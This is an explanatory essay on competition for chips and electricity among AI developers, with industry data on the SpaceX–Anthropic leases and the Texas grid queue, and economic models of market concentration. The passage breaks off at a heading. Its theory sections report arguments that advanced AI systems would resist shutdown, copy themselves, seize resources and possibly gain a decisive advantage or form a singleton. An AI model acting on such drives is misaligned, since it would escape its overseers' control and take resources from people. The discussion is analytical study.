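# Competition for Energy and Compute among Advanced AI Systems, and Whether It Leads to Oligopoly or Cooperation

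## The actors, the resources and the possible outcomes

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres that can each draw as much electricity as a city. The capacity of these chips to train and run AI systems is called compute. Chips and grid connections are both scarce at present, so the firms that build AI, and the states that back some of them, compete for the same supply. Researchers disagree about where this leads. One developer could come to control most of the chips and power. A few developers could fight over them, or agree to divide them in ways that harm everyone else. A larger group could also share them under common rules. The competitors might eventually be AI systems that make their own decisions.

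Two AI developers now depend on the same power connections and chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built a data centre there, Colossus 1, to develop its model Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and in May rented out all of Colossus 1 to a rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year but was growing at an annual rate of eightyfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). xAI was to carry on at a second centre, Colossus 2. But according to SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, quoted in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, Anthropic's share is about 325,000 chips across both centres. SpaceX also concedes there that it must now weigh its own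 needs, such as training the next Grok at Colossus 2, against those of its customer.

Shortage only partly explains why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's report that SpaceX had struggled with data transfer delays and mismatched chips when connecting the site to its other data centres. IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them* adds that Colossus used less than half of its capacity in 2025, and that Musk briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". A competitor may therefore start renting compute to its rivals even if no one has attacked it.

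Several large technology companies considered the same building site in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI and its partner Oracle had talked with the developer Crusoe about enlarging their campus there from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. The extra power was at least a year away, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, and the two firms dropped the plan. Meta then considered the site. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped to court Meta so that the data center would use Nvidia's chips rather than those of its competitor AMD. Microsoft eventually took the site and will have a 900-megawatt power plant beside it. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, points out that Microsoft still owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, whose campus is next to the site.

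An actor here is whoever decides how compute and energy are used. Rival actors also rent compute to one another and own shares in one another, so it is useful to separate the question of how many end up controlling compute and energy from the question of how those that remain deal with each other.

### Why an AI system needs compute and energy

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings using enormous amounts of data, and a larger training run generally produces a more capable model. The first Abilene campus will draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak load, which Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, compares to the demand of 313,000 median American family homes.

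Running a trained model also takes compute. A developer can copy the model at almost no cost, but each copy occupies chips and draws power while it runs, so the supply of compute limits how many copies can work at once. On the day Anthropic announced its Memphis capacity, it used that capacity and other recent deals to double the five-hour usage limits of its programming tool, Claude Code, for most paying customers.

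An AI system could want compute for reasons similar to a developer's, even if its goal has nothing to do with chips or electricity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems will show certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteract them. He wrote that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. More chips would let the robot search more moves and so win more games.

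In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea and called it instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more chips and power, and chips held by a rival don't help it. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to cure a disease. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

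In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival or gather resources. One reply is that his models leave out the relevant kind of action, gathering means now for use later. The reply seems right, but it does not restore the thesis for every goal. A system that must deliver one report by noon, for example, has little use for a second data centre. The argument for convergence has force for goals that another chip would still help achieve, even when the system already has a million.

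A system can have a reason to acquire resources without having a reason to fight for them. In a 2009 note on his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro describes systems that make themselves so complex that rivals must waste resources keeping track of them. He calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction". Because it uses up every side's resources, all of them have an incentive to find a peaceful arrangement. Posing a hard problem also appears to be easier than solving one, so weaker systems might survive alongside stronger ones.

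### Owners and systems

People currently make the decisions about energy and compute. Musk chose to rent out Colossus 1, and Anthropic's managers chose to pay for it. Nearly all the evidence on competition for compute therefore concerns firms and states, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about AI systems that act for themselves. If an AI system negotiates a lease on Anthropic's behalf, Anthropic is still the actor. The system becomes an actor once it decides where compute goes and its owner cannot, or in practice does not, overrule it.

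Firms are a good guide to how such systems would behave only if certain conditions hold. The systems must have lasting goals that more compute would help them achieve, as firms have the goal of profit. They must also be able to keep the compute they acquire. A firm can rely on a court to enforce its lease, but an AI system has no legal standing to do so and would need a human front, a change of law or some means of force. The comparison also depends on how the systems can compete. Anthropic, for example, does not have to guard its Memphis chips against seizure by Google. If no court or police force could restrain the systems, states would be a better comparison, because they have no reliable enforcer above them.

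The comparison between AI systems and firms is weakest when it comes to promises. A company cannot prove that it will keep its word next year. Bostrom suggests that an agent able to change its own goals could make keeping past commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of a future with many AI systems, describes programs that read each other's code and cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise stop them. Nobody has shown that this works for large, opaque systems. If it did, some failures of cooperation among firms would be weak evidence about AI.

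Copying makes it harder to count the actors. Bostrom writes that software agents that duplicate themselves and swap memories might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of persons, and that it might be better to distinguish them by their final goals than by their bodies. By that rule, a thousand copies with one shared goal are a single actor. Two copies of the same model that faithfully serve two rival firms add no actors, because the firms still make the decisions.

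### Five outcomes on two axes

The table sorts the possible outcomes by the number of actors and by how they deal with one another. The last column uses the example of a world with 100 units of compute.

| Outcome | Number of actors | How they deal with one another | With 100 units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | No other actor or group can effectively oppose it | One actor decides on all 100 |
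| Competing oligopoly | A few | They outbid and outbuild one another | Four hold 25 each, and each tries to win chips and customers from the rest |
| Cartel | A few | They restrain their competition for their own benefit, usually at outsiders' expense | Four hold 25 each and agree to limit output and keep a fifth out |
| Federation | A few or many | They keep separate goals but give a common authority binding power over some shared matters | Members let a common body set each one's share and punish overuse |
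| Many small competitors | Many | Each buys and sells at prices that it cannot move alone | A thousand hold 0.1 each |

The competing oligopoly and the cartel have the same number of actors and the same division of chips, so they cannot be told apart by market share alone. A cartel and a federation both involve cooperation, but only a federation has a common authority that can bind its members. Those members could still use that authority against outsiders.

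The term singleton comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006), which defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or a moral code so widespread and well enforced that it steers the whole of society. A singleton may contain many different agents with their own goals, so the border with federation is a matter of degree. An authority that allots chips and electricity would fall short of Bostrom's definition if its members could still resist it on everything else, and would meet it if they could no longer resist it on anything.

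For people who hold none of the compute, the number of actors may matter a good deal. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be advocates for humanity, and humans may find a place in a coalition. They tentatively judge that several survivors are safer than one. This reasoning holds only if the systems turn out well or badly independently of each other, which is doubtful where developers train them by the same methods on similar data. They also grant that long wars among AI systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty", so even their case for more survivors depends on how the survivors deal with one another.

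### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, shows why rivals may fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all. Suppose developers A and B serve the same customers and buy from the same chip maker and power company. Each year, each developer can hold its compute steady or expand it. The invented payoffs below are yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's listed first.

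| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A expands** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both hold back, each earns 3. If A alone expands, it takes B's customers and earns 5, and B earns nothing. If both expand, they bid up the price of chips and power, neither takes the other's customers, and each earns 1.

If B holds back, A earns 5 by expanding and 3 by holding back. If B expands, A earns 1 by expanding and nothing by holding back. A does better by expanding in either case, and so does B. Both therefore expand and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had held back. This result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium, because either developer could raise its earnings from 3 to 5 by expanding.

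Repeated play can change the result. Suppose that the two developers meet every year with no known final year, and that each holds back until the other expands, then expands permanently. A developer that expands first gains 2 in that year, since it earns 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later year, since it earns 1 instead of 3. If both care enough about later years, restraint is the better choice for each, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium of the repeated game. Permanent expansion is still an equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the final year is known, cooperation fails in theory, because neither developer has a reason to hold back in that year, so neither has a reason to in the year before, and so on back to the first.

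The outcome depends on the order of the payoffs. If the reward for expanding alone falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because demand is limited, each developer does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium even in a single round, and the only difficulty is trusting that the other side sees it the same way. The table also leaves out trade. SpaceX and Anthropic compete, but a given chip was worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, so there was a price at which both preferred the deal. The table omits the payoffs of outsiders too, so two developers that hold back to allow time for safety tests look the same in it as two that hold back to keep prices high.

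### From one ruler to many minds

In his 2006 note, Bostrom defined a singleton and proposed the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He thought this more likely true than not, citing the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expected that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races, and could become permanent once it had good enough surveillance. The historical trend is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the number of independent states has grown within living memory. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also warned that a bad singleton would have no neighbours that might outcompete it or take in its people,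 as a bad state does.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom examined how AI could produce a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A project far enough ahead of the rest would have what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for complete world domination, and could use it to stop others from catching up. He also devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes, in which several or many powerful systems survive the transition to superintelligence. He said a singleton could still form afterwards, for instance by treaty.

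The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that one project could get so far ahead of the rest, has described the alternative, a world of many competitors, in the most detail. Bostrom's note cites his 1998 paper on a race to colonise space, in which competing settlers burn up the resources they are racing for. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined a society of "ems", software emulations of human brains. Ems are cheap to copy, so they multiply until their wages barely exceed the cost of the hardware, energy and cooling they need, and compute and power remain scarce. However, most ems are copies of a small number of highly productive people, and Hanson expects the copies of each person to form a clan whose members trust and help one another. If each clan makes decisions as a unit, a world of billions of minds could have rather few actors.

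## Who holds scarce compute and power, and how it is shared out

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three developers that probably used the most, rent nearly all of the compute they use. The number of actors therefore depends on whether one counts chip owners, the developers that use the chips, or the suppliers that both rely on.

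### From chip design to grid connection

Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Meta and Microsoft also design AI chips, but Epoch finds that they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. Because the chips differ in performance, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, based on how many calculations each can perform per second compared with Nvidia's H100. For example, Epoch's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 Epoch put the world total above 15 million, which requires over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

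Fabrication is more concentrated than design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC in Taiwan for their most advanced chips, and new factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire memory output for 2026. A shortage at TSMC or the memory makers holds back several chip designers at once, which limits how much a buyer gains from having five designers to choose from.

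SpaceX wants to make its own chips. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of SpaceX's stock-market prospectus filed in June, describes Terafab, a venture with Tesla and Intel. Terafab's long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of compute hardware a year, about a hundred times the power demand of all the AI chips in Epoch's January count. At the time of the filing, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no specific projects, timetable or budget.

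Data centres take less time to build than chip factories. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a 100-megawatt centre online on an undeveloped site. It says it started the first cluster of Colossus 1, inside an existing factory, in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91 days. Those times cover only the first chips at each site, and a campus can operate for months at part of its announced size. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene by September 10, 2026. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) reports that Epoch puts the capacity of those six at 618 megawatts. Epoch estimates that the last two started up around November 1, though Oracle has not confirmed this.

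Money has been easier to find than electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. SpaceX's AI division alone spent $7.7 billion in the first quarter, compared with $12.7 billion in all of 2025. American electricity generation, by contrast, grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while China's recently grew about twice as fast. These electricity figures come from the prospectus of SpaceX, which has a reason to stress the grid's limits because it hopes to sell computing from orbit.

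Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Compute is still scarce because the leading developers want even more.

### Owners and users

The combined share of the five large owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world total and Meta roughly a tenth, leaving a little over a third for the other three. All five are American, so American firms own at least 71% of the compute in Epoch's data. The data also count Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but Epoch warns that the data miss some chips. The compute used to train notable models is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all of it, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. Neither figure shows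 where the chips are, which matters because an American company's data centre abroad still depends on a foreign government for its power.

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute the leading American developers used, regardless of who owned it. The medians and ranges below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
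|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

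The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, Epoch estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the time, which would give the five developers about 38%. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the share would be just over half. Epoch thinks the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models such as DeepSeek's, and systems largely unrelated to chatbots, including those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

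### Price, contracts, rationing and public decisions

One way to allocate scarce capacity is by price. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Higher prices move chips towards the developers willing to pay the most, who may have the most useful products or just the most generous investors.

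Developers also reserve capacity in long contracts, often before anyone has built it. In April 2026 Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added a supplier, CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Most of the gigawatts from Amazon and Google were years away, although Amazon aimed to have one gigawatt of its own chips running for Anthropic by the end of 2026. OpenAI, which had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple what it spent the year before. A developer that arrives later may be unable to get capacity for the next two years, even if it would pay more, because others have already reserved it.

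A company that owns its chips still has to ration them among its departments. Google says that about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's Gemini models. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. That is why DeepMind may have had less compute than OpenAI, even though Google owns more than any other company. Outside analysts thought that Meta divided its compute about equally between advanced AI and its recommendation systems in 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then promised researchers at its new AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

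Public authorities decide who may connect to the grid, and in Texas they have overridden both price and contracts. Large users there apply to ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of the state. By August 2026 its queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, which together asked for 474 gigawatts. Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that much of the load would never come. Part of the excess comes from duplicate requests, because a developer that wants one data centre but applies at five sites is counted five times.

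On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large applicants (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). It also stopped allowing data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits indefinitely (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*).

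Texas appears to have lifted only part of its freeze in November, though news reports said it had ended. The environmental regulator resumed normal reviews on November 16, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended its own pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT must file its findings by December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. The first permit after the halt appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase in south Texas, but the permit will be of little use if SpaceX cannot get power. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

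During the pause, ERCOT began to sort projects by how firm they were. In September it provisionally placed 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 gigawatts) in a second. It excluded 373 projects (302.2 gigawatts) from Batch Zero. Under a 2025 state law, applicants must pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept disconnection in an emergency and prove that they control a site. The utility commission's staff have since proposed a standard contract that would also let ERCOT reallocate a customer's transmission capacity in certain circumstances. They have asked whether to forbid customers from transferring the contract, which would make grid connections harder to trade than chips.

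A pause like this affects some developers more than others. Kern finds that the projects going ahead in Texas have a customer and their own power supply, such as a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. A company that can pay for a private power plant avoids most of the queue, so public rationing can still favour the richest applicants.

### How SpaceX came to rent compute to its rivals

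SpaceX acquired a large stock of chips and a weak AI business when it bought xAI. The AI division lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter on revenue of $818 million. By June, SpaceX's lease to Anthropic covered about 325,000 chips across the two Memphis centres. Epoch points out that the price, up to $15 billion a year, was more than Anthropic had spent on compute in all of 2025.

The contract was easy to leave. Musk wrote on May 28 that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter comparing the two companies' filings; Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In its prospectus, SpaceX presents the arrangement as a way to earn money from its chips while keeping the option to take them back for its own models.

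The short notice period also helped SpaceX with its regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American stock markets, asked why SpaceX had not published the Anthropic agreements in full. A company must publish any contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX replied on June 1 that it was not dependent on the agreements, because either party could end them with 90 days' notice and because the shortage of compute meant it could easily find other customers.

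On June 5 SpaceX disclosed that Google would rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from it. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other company, but it needed what it called bridge capacity to meet demand for its Gemini business service, according to The Next Web. In the table, Google's terms come from Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), Anthropic's June terms from SpaceX's prospectus, and Anthropic's October terms from its own prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

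| Agreement | Monthly payment | Runs until | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion, less in May and June 2026 | May 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December 2026 | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
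| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | Google, if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, 2026 |

Dividing the payments by the number of chips gives about $3,850 per chip per month (roughly $5.30 an hour) for Anthropic's June terms and about $8,400 (roughly $11.50 an hour) for Google's. A count of chips is a poor guide to what a lease is worth, because one new Nvidia chip can do the work of several old ones and both contracts include other equipment. The gap therefore does not show that Google made a bad bargain.

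Contract totals can also overstate committed spending. The Anthropic and Google contracts signed by June had a face value of about $75 billion, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales. SpaceX most likely counted only the months before its customers could leave. Anthropic's October figure of $120.5 billion is also a maximum, reached only if neither company gives notice.

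SpaceX has since added more tenants, including Reflection AI, a smaller developer, and an unnamed customer that will pay $1.11 billion a month from December 1, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). SpaceX's computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

Rent has improved SpaceX's finances. In the third quarter it made a net profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $14.58 billion, after a loss of $541 million in the second, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). A customer that SpaceX calls only "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of that revenue, or about $5 billion, up from 19.5% of a much smaller total in the second quarter. Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, which would make Anthropic SpaceX's largest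 customer, ahead of the US government, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX’s biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX has not confirmed this, but the amount is consistent with a lease partway between the June and October rates. The AI division's revenue for the quarter was $7.56 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, so Anthropic probably supplied about two-thirds of it.

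### Cooperation, trade or dependence

The leases between SpaceX and Anthropic are ordinary trade, not cooperation in the sense of a cartel or a federation. The published terms do not limit competition between the two companies, and no common authority governs them. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data, and both companies still sell AI to the same kinds of customers. A data centre that several developers jointly owned and ran under shared rules would be closer to cooperation.

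Trade can still create dependence, which depends on what each side would lose if the other left. If Anthropic cancelled everything and the chips it rents stood idle for three months after the notice period, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion at the full October rate, nearly two-thirds of its revenue for the third quarter. If SpaceX found new tenants at once but had to charge 20% less, it would lose about $620 million a month. In its reply to the regulator, SpaceX assumes something close to the second case, which is reasonable while compute is short.

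Anthropic would have a harder time in the same conditions. It would have 90 days to replace several hundred thousand chips, but a new data centre usually takes about two years, and other developers have reserved much of the upcoming capacity. Amazon, Google and CoreWeave also supply Anthropic, but Google is a competitor and was itself short enough of compute to rent from SpaceX. Musk, who was to hold about 82% of the votes after SpaceX went public, would in practice decide whether the company gives notice.

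While compute is scarce, SpaceX can replace Anthropic more easily than Anthropic can replace SpaceX. A glut would reverse their positions, because Anthropic could move to a cheaper supplier and SpaceX would be left with the chips. The October terms suggest that both companies wanted more certainty than they had in June. Under the earlier terms, either could have given notice from about August 2026 and left by November. Now neither can leave before about April 2027. SpaceX may have wanted a firmer commitment before it installed more chips, or Anthropic may have wanted one before it came to rely on them, but the filings give no motive. The change adds only a few months of commitment, which is very little for a contract meant to run into 2029.

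In April 2026 SpaceX also agreed to supply chips to Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, and got an option to buy the company for $60 billion. It has since signed a merger agreement. Unlike the Anthropic leases, which have helped a rival grow, this deal led to one fewer independent company.

### Why a few owners need not mean a few developers

Concentration is greatest at the start of the supply chain, where one company makes most advanced AI chips and three make nearly all the memory. Ownership of compute is less concentrated. Five companies own 71% of it, and none owns much more than a quarter. Use is spread more widely still, and the five leading developers together probably account for less than half.

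Access to compute can be spread more widely than ownership because owners earn money by renting it out. Chips lose value as newer ones appear, so an owner that leaves them idle to hurt a competitor loses money. SpaceX's AI division now earns its money mainly by renting capacity to other developers. Competition among owners also protects tenants. Anthropic rents from at least four companies, and if one of them raises its price or favours its own laboratory, the others have a reason to offer more capacity. This protection fails if the owners act together, if none of them has spare capacity, or if one buys up chips to keep them from competitors.

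The number of developers could also shrink without any change in who owns the chips. Epoch gives a simple illustration. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and that each quadruples its own compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. In the sixth year the formula gives 112%, so the two companies would have to slow down before then. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and has only a few years of data on the two companies' growth. But quadrupling was OpenAI's actual pace in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic was probably growing faster.

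Once the leading developers use most of the compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry's compute quadruples too. Epoch calculates that spending on chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, a leading developer's compute could grow no faster than the supply of new chips allowed, unless it took capacity from someone else.

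## How scarcity can leave only a few actors

A developer can end up with fewer rivals without taking chips or power from any of them. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million do. A developer that cannot earn that cost back eventually has to leave the market or sell itself to one that can.

### Fixed costs and the number of firms

To work out how many firms a market can hold, economists often start from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take all of it. Let *a* be the price at which customers stop buying altogether, *c* the cost of supplying one unit, and *S* the size of the market, so that doubling *S* doubles what customers buy at any given price. If *n* identical firms each choose their best output given what the others produce, each sells *S*(*a*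 − *c*)/(*n* + 1) units and makes (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1) on each of them. Each also pays a fixed cost *F*, however much it sells, which leaves

profit per firm = *S* × ((*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1))² − *F*

A new entrant takes some of the existing firms' sales and lowers the price they get for the rest. Firms keep entering until the next one would lose money.

Suppose that *a* − *c* is 100, *S* is 1 and *F* is 400. With four firms, each earns 20² = 400 before the fixed cost and just breaks even. A fifth firm would cut each firm's earnings to 278, so it stays out. If the fixed cost is 900, only two firms survive. They earn 1,111 each before the fixed cost, and a third firm would cut that to 625.

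| Market size *S* | Fixed cost *F* | Firms that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4 |
| 1 | 900 | 2 |
| 4 | 400 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 4 |

A market four times as large supports nine firms if the fixed cost stays at 400, but only four if the fixed cost also quadruples. In general, *n* + 1 cannot exceed (*a* − *c*) × √(*S*/*F*), so the ratio of market size to fixed cost determines how many firms the market can support.

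The formula assumes that a firm can serve any number of customers at the same unit cost. In *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026), by contrast, unit costs rise with output, and a firm's profit approaches a limit as the market grows. Similarly, a developer short of chips cannot serve all the new customers in a growing market, which leaves room for another firm.

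### Fixed costs that firms choose

The table doesn't explain why the fixed cost should grow with the market. The economist John Sutton offered an explanation in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Sutton called sunk costs exogenous if technology dictates them, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, and endogenous if firms choose them, mainly advertising and research. In a larger market, each percentage point of market share is worth more, so every firm has a reason to spend more on attracting customers, and its rivals must match the spending or lose sales. The fixed cost therefore rises as the market grows, and the extra customers pay for a more expensive contest among the same few firms.

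Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give a numerical example. Up to a critical market size, 1,000 in their example, firms spend nothing extra on quality and their number grows with the market. Past that size, they compete by spending more on quality. With the example's parameters, Sutton's equations give just over three firms when this competition begins, falling towards 2.6 as the market grows. (The model allows fractions of a firm.) Prices rise, but quality rises much faster, so customers get more for their money even though they have fewer suppliers.

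Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) later found support for most of his predictions in other data. The minimum level of concentration was lower, and fell faster as markets grew, where technology fixed the entry cost than where firms competed through advertising or research.

### Whether training spending fits

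Training a frontier model looks like a good example of endogenous sunk cost. Developers choose how much to spend, since the technology doesn't fix the amount. They spend more because a larger run usually produces a better model and because their rivals are spending more too. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over fifteen years, and spending on it by a factor of about 3.1 a year. They conclude that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. They also expect the market to grow, but do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than training spending.

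Suppose the market starts with the nine firms in the table, and the fixed cost triples every year while the market only doubles. The entry formula then gives seven surviving firms after one year, five after two, four after three and three after four. If the market also triples every year, all nine survive.

So far, AI developers have found it easier to reach the front than to stay there. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. But during 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired away the leaders of three smaller developers, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, in deals that Korinek and Vipra call "acquisitions-by-proxy". The rising cost of competing seems to have been a large part of the reason. xAI,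 now part of SpaceX, earns most of its revenue from renting out chips.

That last case also shows where Sutton's account fits badly. SpaceX could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, whereas a brewer that leaves the market cannot resell its old advertisements. A developer cannot recover the electricity, salaries and chip time that went into a model nobody wants. The sunk cost is therefore smaller than the headline spending, at least while other developers want the hardware. This makes entering the market less risky and leaving it less costly.

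### Why limited capacity softens competition

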